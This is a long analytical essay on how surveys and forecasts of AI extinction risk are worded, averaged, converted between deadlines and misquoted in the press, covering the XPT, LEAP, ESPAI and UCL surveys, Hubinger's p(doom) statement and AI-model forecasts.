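The 21.5% is also a mean, whereas LEAP's figures are medians. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the median may be much lower than 21.5%. The researchers have published their data, so anyone comparing the two studies can calculate the median.

### The wording and the answer format

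The most dramatic evidence that wording matters comes from a public survey that FRI ran alongside the XPT. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

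The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Some posts mix up the two results. For example, titotal quotes the tournament's report correctly but then compares the 5% for all causes with the 1 in 30 million for AI.

titotal's explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to drift towards whatever number a person has just seen. Lightning strikes and "1 in X" bring lottery odds to mind. But percentages can anchor people too, because the ones we meet in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100. The experiment therefore does not show that the lower answers are better. It shows that at least one set of answers is wrong by several orders of magnitude. FRI also changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear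 how much each contributed.

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which published AI researchers have repeatedly given a median of at least 5% for extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that people who answer 5% mean something far smaller. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers answered 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for minuscule ones. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and that nobody has shown the tiny answers to be more reliable.

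The argument about whole numbers assumes that people have a tiny probability in mind before they answer. Someone with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely may not have a number in mind until they see the answer box, and the format could then influence the number they choose. A better argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who haven't. If 5% were merely a product of the format, more thought should bring it down. But people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

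An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but testing it would mean giving AI researchers and superforecasters the 1-in-X version.

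The MIT and Queensland experts used another format, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who puts a few points on every level just to be safe gives catastrophe a probability of several percent without having thought about it much. Even with practical measures in place, the probability of catastrophe was 5% or more for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. The format may explain part of that, although the study did not test it.

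### Converting between deadlines

A 10% chance in ten years and a 3% chance by 2100 cover different periods, so their ratio of about three doesn't measure how far apart the estimates are. To convert them to the same period, a reader can assume a constant hazard, meaning that the risk is the same in every year that humanity survives. If the chance is p over t years, it is 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t) over T years.

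A 10% risk in ten years leaves a 90% chance of getting through the decade. There are 7.4 decades between 2026 and 2100, and 0.9 to the power 7.4 is about 0.46, so the chance of disaster over the whole period is about 54%. The XPT experts' 3% covered the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. That leaves a 97% chance of getting through 7.8 decades, or about 99.6% for each decade, so the risk per decade is about 0.4%. On the same ten-year basis, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 26.

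However, people often do not believe the hazard is constant. The XPT and LEAP both collected forecasts for three deadlines, so we can calculate the risk per decade that the medians imply for each period.

| Medians used | Until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| LEAP experts, death of over 10% of humanity, slow progress | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
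| LEAP experts, death of over 10% of humanity, rapid progress | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

If the hazard were constant, every row would be flat. But the XPT experts expected very little danger before 2030, according to the medians that Hadshar reports. Converting their 3% for 2100 at a constant hazard gives 1.1% by 2050, which matches their answer, but about 0.3% by 2030, which is some 15 times their answer of 0.02%. Converting that 0.02% the same way gives about 0.2% by 2100, which is too low.

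The conversion works best for accidents that could happen in any year. Spreading the 62% chance of LEAP's smaller harm event evenly over the years to 2050 gives a chance of about 31% by 2035, the same as the figure calculated from the experts' own dates.

Extending a ten-year risk estimate to 2100 by assuming a constant rate works worst when the danger comes from a single transition. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the first superhuman AI kills everyone within ten years, and that humanity will be safe if it doesn't. That person's estimate for 2100 is also 10%, not the 54% that a constant rate would give.

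Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 20% risk of disaster every decade. The chance of disaster is then 10% in the first decade but only about 40% over 74 years, because each decade that passes safely makes it more likely that AI is harmless.

Without an assumption about how the risk changes over time, a 10% chance within ten years means only that the chance by 2100 is at least 10%. A 3% chance by 2100 means only that the chance in the first decade is at most 3%. When a source gives its own forecast for the deadline a writer needs, that forecast is better than one converted from a different deadline.

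### A forecast about the panel

A percentage cited as the probability of an event sometimes measures something else. For LEAP's first report, in 2025, experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, when asked which of three scenarios best matched AI progress so far. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The report presented the experts' average answer, 23%, as the chance they gave to "rapid" progress by 2030.

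Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mismatch. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why it matters. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is the expert's best answer under LEAP's scoring rule.

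An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The published 23% could therefore be several times higher than what the experts believe. It could also be about right, because many people may have misread the question and given their own probability. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so. Others probably did the same, since the question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, but nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

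FRI asked about the panel so that it could score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger of FRI also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that scoreable questions are useful but recommended also asking people directly for their own probability.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but the original version had already spread. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the result as the odds that experts gave to the tech leaders' timeline. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI did ask for a probability, but it was still a probability about the panel's opinion, namely that more than half the panel would agree.

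### Five figures compared

Filling in the same details for every figure shows which ones a writer can fairly compare. In the table below, only the last two give the probability of the same event by the same deadline with no condition attached. They differ by a factor of 900,000, but they come from different groups of people who answered in different formats.

| Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Who answered, and which average | How they answered |
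|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None | LEAP experts, median | As a probability |
| 10% | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | LEAP experts, median | As a probability |
| 21.5% | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or comparable harm | 2030 | No new measures against AI risks | Experts on AI risk, mean | By dividing 100 points among five levels of harm |
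| 3% | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | None | XPT AI experts, median | As a probability, after months of discussion |
| 1 in 30 million | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | College graduates, median | As "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events |

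## How surveys of AI researchers have been quoted

Many claims about what AI researchers believe come from ESPAI, the survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the 2024 results were coming soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys in detail.

### What the survey asked

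In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. It got 738 responses, a 17% response rate. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 people. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 2,778 (15%) of the other 18,459 people responded. The team offered each person $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people especially worried about AI would not be more likely to take part.

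Everyone got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The survey also had three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this. The second asked only about cases where the cause was human inability to control advanced AI. The third was like the first but covered only the next 100 years. The team assigned the versions at random, and nobody saw more than one. These were the answers in 2023:

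| Outcome | People who answered | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

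Grace and colleagues sometimes describe the last column as the share who gave more than 10%. That can't be right for the question about control, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too.

A writer can accurately report from this one survey that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that the average researcher puts it at 19%, or that half of researchers put it at 10% or more. The survey's other questions also support different accounts. A worried writer could report that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. A sceptic could report that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, or that 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers are counted in both sets of figures. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48%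 still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### A narrower outcome rated likelier than a wider one

In both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when researchers were asked about AI advances in general and 10% when they were asked about losing control of AI. Losing control cannot be the more likely cause, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the groups were random and should have held similar views. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a hundred surveys. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

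The same people also gave different answers to similar questions. On average, they put the chance of an extremely bad long-run effect at 9%, well below the means for the three extinction questions. That answer should have been higher, if anything, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and anything comparable, and respondents were assuming that the most powerful kind of AI would be built. It may have been lower because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

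Respondents' answers about dates were more inconsistent. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job until 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks. The blog Slate Star Codex had already said that experts in the 2016 survey contradicted each other "and quite often themselves".

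A writer who compares a 5% estimate from one year's survey with a 10% estimate from another's may be comparing answers to differently worded questions. That twofold difference is much smaller than the 600,000-fold difference in the public's answers when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for "1 in X".

### Who answered and who stayed away

After newspapers covered the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathered objections from AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that writers could use almost any answer to support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without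 specifying how it would happen. Others pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funders promote effective altruism.

A median of zero was possible and would have been reassuring, though Dietterich is right that a headline writer could make even a 1% chance of extinction sound frightening. Van Erven's objection applies to two of the three extinction questions. The third named a cause, though only in general terms, and respondents gave higher answers to it.

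The survey had a response rate of 15%. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 7%, if no non-respondents would have given such an answer, to 92%, if all of them would have. The survey is only informative if the people who answered were roughly like those who didn't.

Grace's reply for AI Impacts reports that respondents rarely skipped questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. The team showed some questions to fewer people, and readers can mistake the resulting small samples for evidence of skipping. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so few of them can have been committed worriers. Those who had thought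 about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment.

The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry, women, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were each underrepresented by 31% to 39%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had guessed that busy senior people would be less likely to reply, and she seems to have been right, given the citation figures. The underrepresentation of highly cited researchers seems to have made little difference to the results, since 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents.

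Some people may still refuse to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace thinks they might be something like 10% of non-respondents and that their effect would be small. A rough calculation supports this, but only by a small margin. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents are like the respondents, the share of researchers giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. If refusers of this kind made up more than about 16% of non-respondents, the median would drop below 5%. In Grace's poll, 2 of the 12 people who replied (17%) gave reasons of this kind, but 12 people are far too few to settle the question.

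Grace answers criticism of the funding by saying that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. That is a reasonable defence of how the team collected answers, but it doesn't address the complaint that people who worry about extinction chose the questions. Mitchell made a similar point about the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. But the questions are public, so readers can judge them without knowing who funded the survey.

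### "Few believe AI is a threat"

Disputes over how surveys of AI researchers are quoted began before ESPAI's best-known results. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote an article in *MIT Technology Review* arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the dangers of advanced AI widely known. According to the article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believe that AI is a threat to humanity.

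Etzioni had asked fellows of the same American AI association one question, about when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and the news site BioEdge reported this as the view of 92% of the experts.

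In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell, who is known for warning about AI, had answered the survey himself. He chose "more than 25 years", which made him one of the experts who supposedly saw no danger. The two added that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

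The subtitle of Etzioni's article was false. The survey supported a narrower claim, that few leading researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence within 25 years. In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous insult to Bostrom and defended the article's data as unique, but he did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear. ESPAI asked about outcomes that same year, and the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad one was 5%.

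Dafoe and Russell's own evidence was selective. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be either "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Someone who gave 14% to the first and 1% to the second would count towards that majority, so the result does not measure how many saw a serious risk of catastrophe. Only 29 of the 100 replied, far fewer than replied to Etzioni's survey.

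Other sceptics have relied on even smaller groups. The blogger alfredmacdonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, answers "they don't", based on replies from ten AI experts to that question on a website. Six answered "unlikely" and two "extremely unlikely", but one answered "likely" and one "near certain". One of ESPAI's answer scales defines "unlikely" as a chance of 10–40%, so a person who calls extinction unlikely could still be among the half of researchers who give it at least 10%.

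### "Half of AI researchers"

One survey result became famous in the spring of 2023. In a talk called "The AI Dilemma", Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we cannot control AI. They asked the audience to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half of the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance of a crash that would kill everyone on board. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in an essay for *TIME* and compared the danger to an approaching asteroid.

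The number came from the 162 people in ESPAI's 2022 survey who got the version about inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, so at least half of them did give 10% or more. With a sample that small, the margin of error on "half" is about eight percentage points either way, and that does not account for the 83% of researchers who did not respond to the survey. Grace's point that few people dropped out in 2023 does not apply here, because 27% of the people who started the 2022 survey never finished it.

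The talk mentioned control, as the survey question had, but Tegmark's essay referred to AI causing extinction in general. That was the subject of the other version of the question, and the 149 people who answered it gave a median of only 5%. Both the talk and the essay left out disempowerment. Grace accepts that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because it is unclear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction.

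The claim was selective because it used the more alarming of two versions of the question and didn't mention the other, but it was not far off. In 2022, 48% of those who answered the long-run question, a much larger group, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The following year, 51% of the 661 people who answered the version about control put the chance at 10% or more. A fair wording would be that about half of the AI researchers who answered one version of a 2022 survey question gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

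Some rebuttals were worse than the claim they disputed. Sundin objects in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that the question had a response rate of 4%, which is roughly the 162 answers divided by the 4,300 or so people the team had contacted. But most of those people never saw the question, because it went to a random part of the sample. The survey's response rate was 17%, and over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. Sundin could have used the 17% to make a sound objection about non-response.

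The aeroplane comparison also has problems. Aircraft engineers know the machine they built and have decades of crash records for similar ones, whereas AI researchers were guessing about systems that did not exist. A flight also ends within hours, but the survey question had no deadline. The comparison's one good point is that a risk can be unacceptable even if most experts expect things to go well. Harris and Raskin could have made that point with a much lower figure than 10%, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, or even with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

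### The hopeful version

Optimists can quote the same survey. Sundin also mentions another question, with more responses, on which "twice as many" researchers apparently took the hopeful side. This is presumably the question about long-run effects. In 2022 the median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5% for an extremely bad one. A typical respondent therefore thought an extremely good outcome twice as likely as an extremely bad one, and both unlikely. These medians don't measure how many researchers were hopeful.

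The statement "half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance that AI will be extremely good for humanity" is exactly as accurate as the claim about extinction, because the median was 10%, and it is based on more answers. It would be wrong to conclude from either claim that researchers expect the outcome it describes. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, so a writer who quotes only one leaves out that most of them believed AI could turn out very well or very badly.

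The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. A writer could quote the first trend to show that researchers were growing more worried, or the second to show that they weren't. The mean for an extremely bad outcome would support the second claim even better, because it fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

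### "A 5% chance"

In January 2024, many headlines about the 2023 results reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This is a fair headline summary of the median, and 5% is more cautious than the mean or the "half" claim. But it makes a wide disagreement sound like a consensus. On the general extinction question, about a quarter of respondents gave 20% or more, while others gave close to zero. The headlines also left out disempowerment, as the 2023 talk and essay had.

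They also left out earlier surveys. In 2019 another team asked the question about long-run effects to researchers who had published at the same two conferences that ESPAI used in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the 524 participants gave a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. A writer who used the 2% would have had a less dramatic headline, but could still have concluded that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Grace publishes such numbers mainly because people used to say nobody in the field was worried, and either figure is enough to refute that.

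Writers can easily misquote "researchers gave a 5% chance" as "5% of researchers think there is a high chance". The second statement is false, because between 38% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question. Even if "high" means at least 25%, about one respondent in ten gave that much on the question about long-run effects, which had the lowest mean of the four questions.

### "Only 3% worry"

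In 2026 a much lower number began to circulate. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) took it from a survey by a team at University College London. The team had collected the answers in the summer of 2024 and first reported on them in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The full results are in a paper by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*

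The researchers emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online repository, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read the 3,718 answers and assigned each one to up to three of 51 categories. About 126 answers, or 3.4%, were categorised as existential risk.

The question asked for only one worry, so people who named something else may also have been worried about extinction. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity and was nearly certain to flood the internet with lies could have named the lies. The 3%, which is a share of people, therefore does not contradict ESPAI's 5%, which is a probability.

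Respondents could name only one worry, so every category got a small percentage. The largest, malicious use, got 10.6%, and misinformation got 8.8%. When O'Donovan and colleagues let the same researchers tick as many possible harms as they liked from a list, disinformation was among the top three. The 8.8% therefore doesn't show that more than 90% of AI researchers are unworried about misinformation, as the headline's logic would imply. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than 30% thought the same of each of the other ten scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe.

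The results also depend on how answers are grouped. "Alignment and control" was mentioned in 4.0% of answers, "advanced AI" in 2.0%, "safety" in 1.6% and "disempowerment" in 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, which would be more than malicious use. The true total is probably a little lower, because some answers fell into two categories and not everyone who mentioned control or safety was thinking of extinction. But O'Donovan and colleagues combine four categories about how people use AI, and report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. They could have combined the categories about advanced AI in the same way.

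The headline is therefore false, although the article correctly explains that almost nobody ranked existential risk as their top concern. Karanam, a member of the survey team, used a similar headline in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The answer given is "Our survey suggests not", which the survey question can't support. Karanam's text more carefully describes the 3% as people who were *most* worried about existential risk, and adds that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group wrote about control or alignment.

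The 3% figure from the London survey is better evidence than ESPAI of what AI researchers think about unprompted, because ESPAI's questions mention extinction and the London survey's open text box does not. The figure is a good reply to a writer who claims that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction. It doesn't help estimate how likely they think extinction is, which O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask. They argue that asking researchers for predictions treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. ESPAI's answers do show a great deal of uncertainty, but a headline that gives only the median leaves that out.

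The two teams have criticised each other's methods, and even the gap between their response rates depends on which figures one picks. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their London survey, counting everyone who started it. Grace puts that rate at 4%, counting only the answers that O'Donovan's team analysed, and compares it with 15% for ESPAI, a figure that includes people who did not finish and leaves out emails that bounced. Counting finished surveys as a share of all emails sent gives 5.3% for the London survey and 13% for ESPAI. ESPAI did better on any of these measures, but its rate was about two and a half times as high when counting finished surveys, compared with nearly four times in Grace's comparison.

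Both surveys are also getting old. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the questions differ, and someone can want AI companies to slow down because they worry about jobs or misinformation without thinking that extinction is likely.

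## How the figures of individuals and forecasters have been quoted

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from a research job at Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

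Hubinger's statement was more precise than most p(doom) figures because it specified an event, the death of all humans, and a deadline of roughly September 2036. The ">" made the figure a minimum, so his estimate could have been 11% or 90%, and "I personally think" marked it as his own opinion. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quoted the rest of the post, in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, built by AI systems that improve themselves.

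### How the statement changed

Some reports changed the period that a forecast covered. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which fits Coxon's post but not Hubinger's, although the article then quoted both accurately. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the risk by that date.

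Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped Hubinger's "more than" from the headline. The summary gave the 10% as the risk "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger did not attach. If proper safeguards had an even chance of arriving in time and would remove the danger completely, a 10% risk without them would be a 5% risk overall, half of Hubinger's minimum. But Maxwell did mention in the summary that current risks are low, which Axios left out of its article on the debate.

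Some outlets also chose verbs that treat the risk as an established fact. McGreevy (2026) has a careful headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, but the page's title is "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". Scribner wrote that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity. Both verbs imply that the claim is true, but nobody knows whether this risk is above 10%. "Non-zero" is also a much weaker claim than Hubinger's, because a one-in-a-billion chance is non-zero.

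News outlets changed how the 10% figure sounded by comparing it with other probabilities. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put the risk slightly below the chance that the Jets, an American football team, would reach the 2026 playoffs. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Both comparisons convey the size of 10%, but like Harris and Raskin's aeroplane, they come from fields with long records. Axios noted that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people who hear the figure from someone with Hubinger's job title will assume it is an expert estimate.

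### What the press set beside it

Journalists gave the 10% some context by quoting other people's figures. The economist and columnist Tim Harford did the same in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a sceptical reply published in October. The choice of figures differed a great deal between articles.

| Article | Estimates quoted beside Hubinger's |
|---|---|
| Axios, on the debate | Hinton 10–20%; Elon Musk up to 20%; Amodei 25% |
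| Scribner, also for Axios | Yampolskiy 99.99%; Musk about 20%; Amodei 10–25%; Hinton 10–20%; LeCun "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Shendruk | Sam Altman above 0%; Amodei 10–25%; Musk 10–30%; Dan Hendrycks above 80%; Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%; further down, results from the XPT |
| Harford | Hinton 10%; AI forecasters under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, for about a billion deaths |

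The two Axios articles came out on the same day, but only Scribner's mentions that a prominent researcher thinks the danger is small. Scribner also quotes Hinton's remark that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The other article gives Hinton's 10–20% estimate without that remark.

Shendruk criticizes p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign", yet the article's table of five people's estimates includes no low one. The table lists Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "above 0%", which fits almost any belief. From the XPT, Shendruk cites only the highest group median, 4.75%, in the text, and the others appear only in a chart. Extreme figures can be as useful to a critic as to a campaigner, because a column of high, scattered numbers makes estimating p(doom) look silly.

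Sources also describe the same person's figure differently. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but Shendruk lists him at 10–25% under a definition of p(doom) as human extinction. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

### Forecasts made by AI models

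Harford's low figures come from that same FRI page, which launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) three days after Hubinger's post. (Harford calls it the "Automatic AI Risks Outlook".) AIRO collects forecasts from four leading AI models, each of which searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with a short explanation. FRI publishes the median of the four. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts update every week.

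The event is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. FRI asked the LEAP experts a similar question in May and June 2026.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models in AIRO, September 10, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Harford quotes a figure of under 5% by 2050, but the launch page has 6%. The forecast may have fallen by the time Harford looked, although the 8.5% Harford quotes for catastrophes from any cause matches the launch page.

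Harford concludes that the AI forecasters "do not foresee our imminent demise", which is fair, but their figures are not directly comparable with Hubinger's. They cover any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and the models' probability of extinction can only be lower, so this difference makes the gap look smaller. The 2030 deadline makes it look larger because it is almost six years earlier than Hubinger's. If the risk is constant between 2030 and 2050, AIRO's launch figures imply about a 2% chance of catastrophe by September 2036. Hubinger's minimum is about five times that, even though the models' figure is for a broader event, so the disagreement is real but smaller than the 20-fold gap between 10% and 0.5% suggests.

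A worried writer could quote the same page, where the AI models' figure for the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is three times the human experts'. The models' figures range from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Their median is 6%, so the other two must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, and anyone who quotes only the 1.5% has picked the outlier.

It is unclear how much weight these forecasts deserve. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting accuracy. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that these successes are on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, and that researchers still need to learn how quickly the skill fades on other kinds. Whether a catastrophe will happen by 2050 is a very different kind of question. The four models also come from just two companies and can find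 the human forecasts online, so their median does not combine four independent opinions.

### Lists of p(doom)

Scribner's statement that the odds depend on who you ask links to a list of people's estimates kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. A campaign group can compile accurate figures, but it also chooses whose to include, and readers who follow a link from a news explainer may not expect a campaign group to have made that choice.

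Another widely read online list had 39 names in late 2026, including leading computer scientists but also three technology journalists and podcasters, a live streamer and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Thirteen of the 39 gave at least 50%, and only four clearly gave less than 1%. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, by contrast, only about a quarter of AI researchers gave 20% or more on the general extinction question.

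Some of the entries are not what they seem:

- Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the funder Open Philanthropy, is down for 10–90%. In 2022 Karnofsky wrote that people should not be confident either way about an AI takeover if powerful AI arrived very soon, and gave under 10% and over 90% as examples of too much confidence. Anyone who takes the midpoint credits Karnofsky with a 50% estimate that Karnofsky did not give.
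- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is down for 5–50%, with a date in May 2025. The figure comes from an interview in 2011. The 2025 date is when an editor looked up the page.
- Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, is down for 50%. That was the chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Christiano's figure for an AI takeover was about 20%.
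- Hinton has two figures, over 50% as a personal impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Both Axios articles used the lower one.

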